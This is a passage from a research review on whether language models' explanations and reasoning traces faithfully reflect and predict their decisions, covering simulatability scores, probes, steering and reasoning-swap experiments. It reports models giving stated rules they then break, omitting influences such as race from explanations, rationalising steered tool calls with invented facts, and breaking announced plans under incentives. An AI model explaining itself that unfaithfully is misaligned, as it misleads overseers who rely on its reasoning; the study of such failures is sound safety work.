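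A reasoning trace that helps predict choices comes closest to the third achievement, but it can fall short in two ways. The model may not have used the trace to reach its prediction. Even if it did, the trace describes how the model predicted the choice, and the person may have reached that choice in another way. Wang's main example is research that used reinforcement learning to train models to write reasoning traces and predict people's choices between gambles. A trace could refer to fear of losses and lead to the right prediction even if the person was following a simpler rule.

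Wang therefore asks researchers to state what an explanation is supposed to identify, such as sensitivity to losses or attention to a particular payoff. They should then show that the explanation passes a test that would rule out weaker systems, such as one that sees the choice and uses textbook psychology to write a story that fits it. The test has to suit the claim, so eye movements might test a claim about attention, and changing what counts as a loss might test a claim about losses. Passing supports the claim only for the task and population tested.

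For example, suppose someone receives $100 and may then bet on a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. A person who gives losses twice the weight of gains refuses, because 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45. A person who dislikes uncertainty about the final amount may also refuse, so we can't tell from a refusal which explanation is right. Suppose both people are instead offered a choice between a sure $100 and a coin toss that pays $210 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same as before, so the second person refuses the toss again. The first person no longer sees a possible loss and accepts, because 0.5 × 210 = 105 is more than 100. If people change their choices in this way, that supports the explanation based on losses.

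Wang thinks the strongest opposing view is that accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible rationale counts as explanation. Its supporters can add that people's own accounts of their choices are often incomplete or invented afterwards, so it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Wang replies that psychologists already treat people's accounts as data that need checking.

If a company only wants to forecast sales, the opposing view matters little, because a wrong explanation does no harm as long as the forecasts remain accurate. It matters once the company acts on the explanation. A sunscreen may sell badly because it costs too much or because customers doubt that it works. Both explanations may predict the same low ratings, but cutting the price would help only if the first is right. An experiment that varied only the price could show whether customers who complained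 about it would buy the sunscreen at a lower price.

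## Whether a model's explanation helps predict its next answers

A model's explanation may predict the model's own behaviour better than it predicts outcomes the model doesn't influence. The test here is whether an observer who sees the model's earlier answer and its explanation can predict the model's next answer, correct or not, better than an observer who sees the earlier answer without the explanation.

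### Early tests of simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the answer it accompanies. Such explanations often give the answer away. The researchers estimated that even human-written ones did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. To keep this label leakage from dominating the result, they separated the explanations that revealed the answer on their own from those that didn't, calculated the gain in accuracy for each group, and averaged the two gains. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations give the answer away and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted gain is 10.

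Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided the problem by testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answer to a different question. They call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is a good guide to the model's answers even though it is false.

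Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions, then asked people to infer the explaining model's answer wherever its explanation and some common sense settled it. On yes-or-no questions, these inferences matched the model's answers about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, rates the researchers considered low. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. An explanation's plausibility was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of people's inferences from it (about 0.02), although the raters agreed moderately well about which explanations were plausible.

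The study had no condition without explanations, so people might have predicted many of the same answers unaided. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated benchmark, included that control. Averaged across its topics, none of the four explanation methods tested helped predict the behaviour of two small models of the time. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the more general problem that observers may predict a model's behaviour from their own knowledge of the world instead of from its explanation.

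### Measuring the gain on real cases

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that would still work on strong models, unlike tests that depend on a planted hint misleading the model. They took cases from seven existing datasets. Six describe people, and the model must judge, for example, whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon resign, or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

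The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. In the six datasets about people, the second case was another row of the same table that differed from the first in at most two features. In Moral Machines, the second case had the same types of character in different numbers. Using real rows avoids impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. An earlier method produced such combinations by changing one feature at a time. Because the paired cases are similar, an observer also needs less outside knowledge to reason from one to the other.

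Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered both questions in each pair. With each answer, they wrote a detailed assessment and listed the factors that mattered most. Five predictor models then guessed the second answer with and without seeing the explanation of the first. They were prompted to follow the answering model's judgement even where they disagreed with it.

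A rise in accuracy is harder to achieve when the baseline is already high, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, meaning they removed a third of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same NSG but removes only about three errors per hundred predictions instead of ten. An NSG of 1 means every prediction made with explanations was right, and a negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

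### How much the explanations helped

Without explanations, the predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, and with them, 70% to 82%. NSG ranged from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37% for Gemma-3-4B. The smallest models had the lowest NSG, but above a modest size, further increases made little difference. GPT-5 nano scored 33% and the much more capable GPT-5.2 scored 35%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

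NSG was highest on diabetes, at 42.8%. The models were right about who had diabetes only 42% to 67% of the time, so the explanations were useful for predicting answers that were often wrong.

Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where they reduced the predictors' errors by an average of 6.0%. Gemma-3-12B's explanations of its answers to these dilemmas increased errors by 30.4%. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the reductions were also small, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma-3-27B. Models may be worse at explaining judgements of this kind, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

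If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can make it perfectly predictable. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The models' actual explanations scored 35.6% and 34.9%, about 46% and 38% of those limits, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

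For the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning traces are available, the researchers also gave predictors the trace in place of the explanation. The traces helped, but consistently less than the explanations. They averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, and may scatter the important factors among other remarks, whereas the explanation prompt asked for those factors directly. Making a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's became slightly more useful, but GPT-5.2's did not.

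### Weak and strong predictors

The gain also depends on who is predicting. Pooling the models gives the following accuracies, in per cent, from which the last column follows:

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 |

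Gemini 3 Flash predicted about as well without explanations as Gemma-3-27B did with them. The comparison is rough because the two strongest predictors covered only about a sixth as many pairs in this analysis. Still, using a better predictor might improve forecasts of a model as much as using the model's explanations. This would be expected if explanations help partly by making existing information easier to use, since a stronger predictor needs less of that help.

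Part of the gain comes from predicting fewer changes when the model's answer had stayed the same. In these cases, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. An explanation can correct this error by identifying what the answer depended on, but a general warning not to overrate small differences might also correct some of it. Adding such a warning to the baseline prompt would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the explanations.

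### Explanations borrowed from another model

The most revealing experiment in the study replaced each explanation with one written by a different model. The other model came from a different family and had given the same answer to the same question. If explanations help only by reporting what drove this particular model, a borrowed one should be of little use. The researchers used the three strongest models in each family, with these results for NSG, in per cent:

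| Family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that, in every model family, a model's own explanation improved predictions more than another model's did, by more than chance would explain. They take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that no outsider has. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model, which was explaining its own answer and had no information about the model being predicted. At these baselines, a model's own explanation produced only about 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred than another model's.

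An explanation written by another model could help the predictor in two ways. It may remind the predictor of relevant facts, such as which test results point to heart disease. Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for this, because it removes only the knowledge that the predictor would have used unprompted. Or models trained on similar text may weigh the facts similarly, so that one model's account of itself is also roughly true of another. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Either way, an NSG of 30% is not enough to show that a model has reported its own decision process, since explanations written by other models score about as high.

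When the researchers exchanged explanations directly between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the borrowed explanations kept between 72% and 90% of the gain, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The lowest figure, for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, has a wide margin of error.

One pair of cases given to these two models shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its next answer. In the first case, both models predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties with a low salary, an entry-level job and under three years at the company would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 emphasised the low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the second case, the woman had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted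 that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when they read that model's explanation of its first answer, and wrong when they read the other model's. As with the loan agent with two possible rules, the models gave the same first answer for different reasons, so the predictors could tell them apart only by reading those reasons.

A model's explanation can help predict its next answers even if the model didn't inspect its own computation. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees tend to leave, that belief could lead it to mention tenure in its explanation and to apply the same belief in the next case. The reasoning models could also reread their traces when they explained an answer. The Gemma 3 models had no traces and still did 1.7 points better with their own explanations, though only 0.8 points better when the researchers included the family's smallest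 model.

### Outsiders who have studied the model

A model is less likely to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider does if the outsider has seen many of its past answers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to judge claims about how a model behaves, each training once on data about itself and once on data about the other. The outsider did as well as the model itself in both cases, so there was no evidence of privileged access. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Llama and Qwen models explained each other's behaviour as well as their own. Neither had a consistent advantage in explaining itself, and success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

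These results are compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. The outside explainers in that study had never studied the model whose explanation they replaced, whereas the outsiders in the training experiments had trained on the model's behaviour. A model's explanation may therefore reveal habits that an outsider could also learn by watching the model for long enough. If so, explanations should be most useful to someone who has seen little of the model, and less useful to a company with records of thousands of its decisions. However, the training experiments used fairly small models, so larger ones might still have an advantage that an outsider can't gain through training.

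### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong about the model's answer after reading it. The rate ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen3-0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. These figures somewhat overstate how often the explanations caused the wrong predictions, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, and some of the model's answers may have been flukes.

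In one of the moral dilemmas, a car that couldn't brake could either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that a car in this situation should generally hold its course, because swerving creates a new danger for people outside the car. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also stated a rule against active intervention and broke it in the same way.

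Both models spared the women each time, which looks like a preference that neither explanation mentioned. It could also be chance, since each model answered each version only once. In a similar dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the prompt required a choice. Repeating both versions many times would distinguish a preference from chance. Either way, a reader who relied on the stated rule would have predicted the wrong answer.

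Some explanations mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, citing mainly her job as an executive. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education did not. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and the pair doesn't show which one mattered because the women differed in both.

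To see whether such omissions were systematic, the researchers compared how often explanations misled when a given feature changed and when it didn't. In the income data, changes in race, sex or age made no difference to the rate, while changes in education or occupation raised it. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the second patient's radiation treatment differed. The explanations seem to have misled more because the models had trouble describing how they used complicated evidence than because they tended to hide a bias. This is only weak evidence against hidden bias, though, because a feature that rarely changes a model's answer will rarely make its explanation misleading, even if the model never mentions it.

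A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how much its explanation helps predict its next answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when the model reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern, but results for the open-weight models were mixed. Stated confidence did not indicate whether the answers were correct. Across all models, 57% of high-confidence answers and 58% of medium-confidence answers were correct.

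### Human readers

All the predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, tested both people and language models on yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. There were seven kinds of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three kinds freely, and the other four each made a specific change to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

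Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than an explanation written afterwards, as Chen and colleagues had also found. The judges' gains may be inflated. A judge first had to decide whether it could infer an answer at all. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one kind of question, below the 50% expected from guessing, so cases in which it declined to answer probably counted as errors. Explanations could then have raised its score just by making it more willing to guess.

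The 28 human participants had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing each question a second time, but the increase suggests that explanations made people feel they understood the model far better than they did.

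The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. They didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed, and sometimes a persuasive detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, which was not a reliable inference.

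Hong and Roth also compared a language model judge's predictions with people's on the same questions. The two agreed only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, which is low for a yes-or-no task. Gains measured with language model predictors may therefore not carry over to human overseers.

### Harder tasks and reasons to mislead

Nearly all of these tests asked for one of two answers to a single question. An agent may choose among dozens of tool calls or write a long reply, and an explanation good enough to predict a yes-or-no answer might rule out few of those options. Mayne and colleagues regard extending their measure to free text as an unsolved problem. They also found that NSG fell as the second case became less similar to the first, so an explanation of one decision helps less in predicting decisions about very different cases.

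NSG is also an average. Suppose a model's explanations help a reader correctly predict 990 routine loan decisions but mislead the reader about the ten largest. The average would look excellent, but a bank that relied on the explanations could still lose most of its money. An auditor worried about this would need to choose pairs of cases from the large loans and report those results separately.

Finally, the models had nothing to gain by misdescribing their criteria. Incentives can matter a great deal, as when GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly all their announcements in the restaurant-bill game. Announcing a plan to a rival differs from explaining a decision to an observer, but a model that expects to lose a reward by explaining itself honestly may treat the observer more like a rival. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations that are useful under neutral conditions would still be useful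 when the model has an incentive to mislead.

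## Whether the written reasoning produces the action

A model's explanation can help an observer predict its next answer even if the explanation played no part in producing the last one. To find out whether reasoning produces an action, researchers have to change the model's internals or its reasoning trace and see whether the action changes. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, a probe can predict the action before the model has written a word, and the reasoning then justifies that action. In others, the model acts on whatever reasoning is in its context, even if researchers have substituted the wrong reasoning.

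### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent's choice between calling a tool and replying without one. Its main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, write a reasoning trace before they act. The requests come from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, where only some requests suit an available tool.

The researchers let each model respond normally and recorded its hidden state x just before the first token of reasoning. They then trained a probe, which multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

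P(tool call) = σ(w · x)

On requests outside its training data, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. Probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but were almost perfect by its end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at its end in over 80% of cases.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar early signals in five models that had not been specially trained for reasoning. Before the models wrote anything, probes predicted their answers with an AUROC above 0.9 on every kind of yes-or-no question tested except logical deduction, where it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

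### Steering the decision

A signal that predicts an action need not cause it. To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the hidden states that came before tool calls (μ₊) and those that came before other replies (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of v to the hidden state at one layer while the model was running:

h′ = h + αv

This is called steering. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest setting, steering changed the following shares of actions, with 100 cases in each cell:

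| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall range of 7% to 79%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions, so the effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the model.

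In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it reasons that the user may want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100. Two language models compared such traces with the normal ones. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 53 of those traces contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. When steering prevented a call, the most common change in the trace was extra hesitation. In one such trace, the model questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it and never ran the search.

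Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the invented reasons as rationalisation, which implies that the action was already fixed. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and its action, so the altered reasoning may have helped produce the action. One of their results points that way. With thinking switched off, the same steering induced a tool call in only 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, compared with 62% with thinking on. If the reasoning merely reported a decision, removing it shouldn't halve the effect. (A longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on, so this isn't conclusive.)

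Cox and colleagues have better evidence of an effect that bypasses the text. Some of their steered models wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. But the researchers also steered the models during the final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly without changing any earlier decision. They had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

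It is easier to show that a model decided early when it writes no reasoning before acting. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines models whose first token shows whether they will call a tool. It reports that this decision passes through a single direction in the hidden state, and that this direction is both necessary and sufficient for the call.

### When a model settles on an answer

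Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from the reasoning so far:

- A probe used the hidden states from all the tokens up to that point.
- A forced answer came from the same model, which had to choose an option immediately.
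- A monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text and named the answer that the model had settled on, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet show one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate only after the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together.

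The researchers measured this difference by how fast the probe's accuracy rose compared with the monitor's. A gap near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became detectable inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so some mismatch remained on the harder questions.

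Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after becoming confident of its answer. In one case, the probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term in question and went through all four options three times. Goodfire, the company behind the research, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word doesn't imply deception. Because the monitor could answer "N/A", a gap means that the model hadn't yet written its answer, and a well-informed outsider might still have guessed it from an easy question.

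Much of the written reasoning was unnecessary for accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept about 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy.

Some passages did reflect real uncertainty. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation were about twice as common in traces where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. But these steps didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that each "wait" marks a change in the model's answer.

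### Swapping the reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task in which the right action is harder to read directly from the prompt. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone. It learns at the start which files are locked. A background job then occasionally switches a file's lock and reports which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log started locked and the job has switched its lock three times, the agent has to work out that the file is now unlocked.

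Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning at each step, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

To test whether the agent acts on what it has written, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. Nothing later in the history mentioned or changed that lock. The model wrote reasoning for both versions. The researchers then combined each history with the reasoning from the other version and recorded the next command. The table shows how often the agent moved the file:

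| Lock in the history | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | Unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| Locked | Locked file | 0 | 0 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. That is nearly as many as the swap could produce, since with the same reasoning the agent moved the file in only 45 pairs when it really was unlocked. In the control (last row), the agent had its own reasoning about the locked file and never moved it, so the violations must come from the content of the swapped reasoning, not from the presence of a reasoning trace.

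When Mouseli and Moayedi edited just the statements about the lock in the agent's own reasoning trace, the action changed in only one pair. The agent seems to follow the trace's conclusion about what to do, so correcting a fact earlier in the trace may not be enough to correct the action.

In a second test, the background job had switched the lock once, so the agent needed to update the original fact. The swap still worked on Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap hardly affected Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swap and 7 without it. That model's own reasoning rarely led it to move the file even when it was unlocked, so the swap had few moves to transfer.

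Other controls suggest that the reasoning does more than give the model extra computation or facts. On one set of saved prompts, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut its violations from 49% of attempts to 6%. Filling the same number of tokens with dots left the rate at 47%. An accurate table of every lock, placed right before the command, lowered it only to 32%. Each percentage comes from about 40 to 100 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is too large to be chance.

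### What an early signal does not show

A signal can predict an action without being a decision to take it, so the two kinds of experiment need not conflict. The hidden state before the first word of reasoning depends only on the prompt. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, a probe may detect that match, which is enough to predict the tool call. A classifier that uses only the prompt's wording is therefore a useful baseline. Mouseli and Moayedi tried such a classifier for the locks. Probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states identified which files were locked with an accuracy of 0.79 (averaged over the two classes), and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.77.

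A probe can also predict the result of reasoning that the model still needs to do. Suppose an agent rejects any loan applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, and always does the division correctly in writing. A probe that detects high debt and low income could predict most of the agent's decisions before it does the division. The agent might still make many mistakes if it had to decide without writing out the division.

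Confident early predictions can also be wrong. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which the probe became 90% confident in an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and its answer changed. Esakkiraja and colleagues report over 80% agreement, so reasoning may have changed up to a fifth of the tool decisions, though some of those disagreements may be the probe's errors.

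*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a model as committed only once the answer it would give immediately is correct and stays correct at every later point checked. In its tests of written calculation, models usually committed near the end of the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals of the final answer from signals of what the model is about to write, and warns against inferring a model's computation from a probe trained on a single target.

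### Difficulty as a condition

Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of task. A model can often tell from the prompt alone whether a tool suits a request, but it struggles to keep track of several changing locks without writing. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this more directly. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7 in a calculation. The shares of continuations that reached a wrong answer were:

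| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Wrong after a changed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers also introduced different kinds of error in different benchmarks, changing numbers or operations in GSM8K and mostly inserting false statements elsewhere, so they tested further combinations. Changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations on a hard arithmetic task, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Inserting false statements in GSM8K led to wrong answers in only 6.5%. Within MMLU, where the format and types of error were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts subject.

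The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. In a random sample, human readers attributed a wrong answer to the changed step in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the paper's own labels. The readers' rate was still higher for that benchmark than for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as Gemma. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed the changed step much less often than either on MMLU (2.7%) and BIG-Bench Hard (16.8%), possibly because training for reasoning taught it to check its work. Its rates also rose as its accuracy fell.

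This fits the results from probes and the swap. A model can recover the answer to an easy question from the prompt, so the written steps make little difference. It depends more on what it has written when the question is hard for that particular model. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could predict larger models' answers earlier than smaller models' answers to the same questions.

However, written reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model could usually reach the same answer without it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed over half its answers about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, even though reasoning had improved accuracy less on that task than on most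 of the others. Jia and Mu's models probably resisted errors on easy problems partly because they could continue to reason after the changed step and so had a chance to recover.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Even when reasoning affects an answer, most of its individual steps may not. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step by generating 50 continuations from just before it and 50 from just after it. They define the step's advantage as

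advantage = P(original answer | reasoning including the step) − P(original answer | reasoning before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. This remark didn't change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. A similar remark later, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

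About 2% of steps in the test sets for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one such step, while responses to GSM8K problems often had none. This is further evidence that reasoning matters more on hard tasks.

An advantage of zero doesn't show that a step was unnecessary. If a model reliably does the next part of a calculation, nearly all the continuations from before that step will include it, and the step will seem to add nothing. For the same reason, a high chance of success at the start doesn't mean the model has already solved the problem. Turning thinking on raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that more problems were "effectively solved before the response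 begins". But the continuations include all the reasoning still to come, so the model may just have become more reliable at working through the problem.

Language models were poor at identifying the important steps from the text. The best model that hadn't been trained on the task scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training raised scores to roughly half of that maximum for responses with wrong answers, but only to 10% to 20% of it for responses with correct answers. Scores may have been higher for wrong answers partly because those responses often went wrong only when the model stated its final answer, which is an easy cue to use.

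### Requiring a rationale for an easy or a hard decision

Suppose a company's agent must write a rationale before it approves an expense claim. If the claim is for $40 and the limit is $50, the agent would probably make the same decision without writing one. The rationale is then weak evidence of what drove the decision, even if every sentence in it is true, and the company could save tokens by not requiring it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers used a probe to estimate whether the agent needed a tool, then started the agent's reply with a sentence that matched the estimate. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, a better trade-off than asking the agent to reason first.

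Now suppose the limit applies to a monthly total, and the employee has cancelled some claims and received refunds on others. The agent may need to write out the calculation to get it right. A reviewer who reads the rationale before the payment goes through has a real chance of catching a mistake that determined the decision. But anyone who can alter the rationale may also be able to change the decision. Because readers are bad at spotting which steps matter, the reviewer should recalculate the total instead of judging whether the reasoning sounds right.

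The agent should also write a new rationale for each claim. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a background job then locked it. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if its old notes were in the prompt and in 10 if they weren't. When it reasoned again with the old notes in the prompt, it moved the file in 21.

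The company can find out which decisions depend on the rationale by rerunning the agent, first without a rationale and then with one from a similar claim that called for the opposite decision. If only the swapped rationale changes the decision, the agent doesn't need a rationale but would follow a bad one. The company would have to repeat these tests when it changes models, because a more capable model may not need to write out the calculation. Further training can also remove this need, since agents trained on reasoning get better at acting without it.

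## What written reasoning leaves out

An agent's action may depend on something its reasoning doesn't mention, even when the reasoning also shapes the action. For example, a model reviewing a loan application might calculate the applicant's debt ratio correctly but also base its decision on the applicant's name without mentioning it. To detect this, researchers need to know what influenced the model, so they usually introduce the influence themselves.

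### The hint test

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they treat the hint as having influenced the answer and check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. The result contradicts the simplest view of chain of thought, in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls that view naive.

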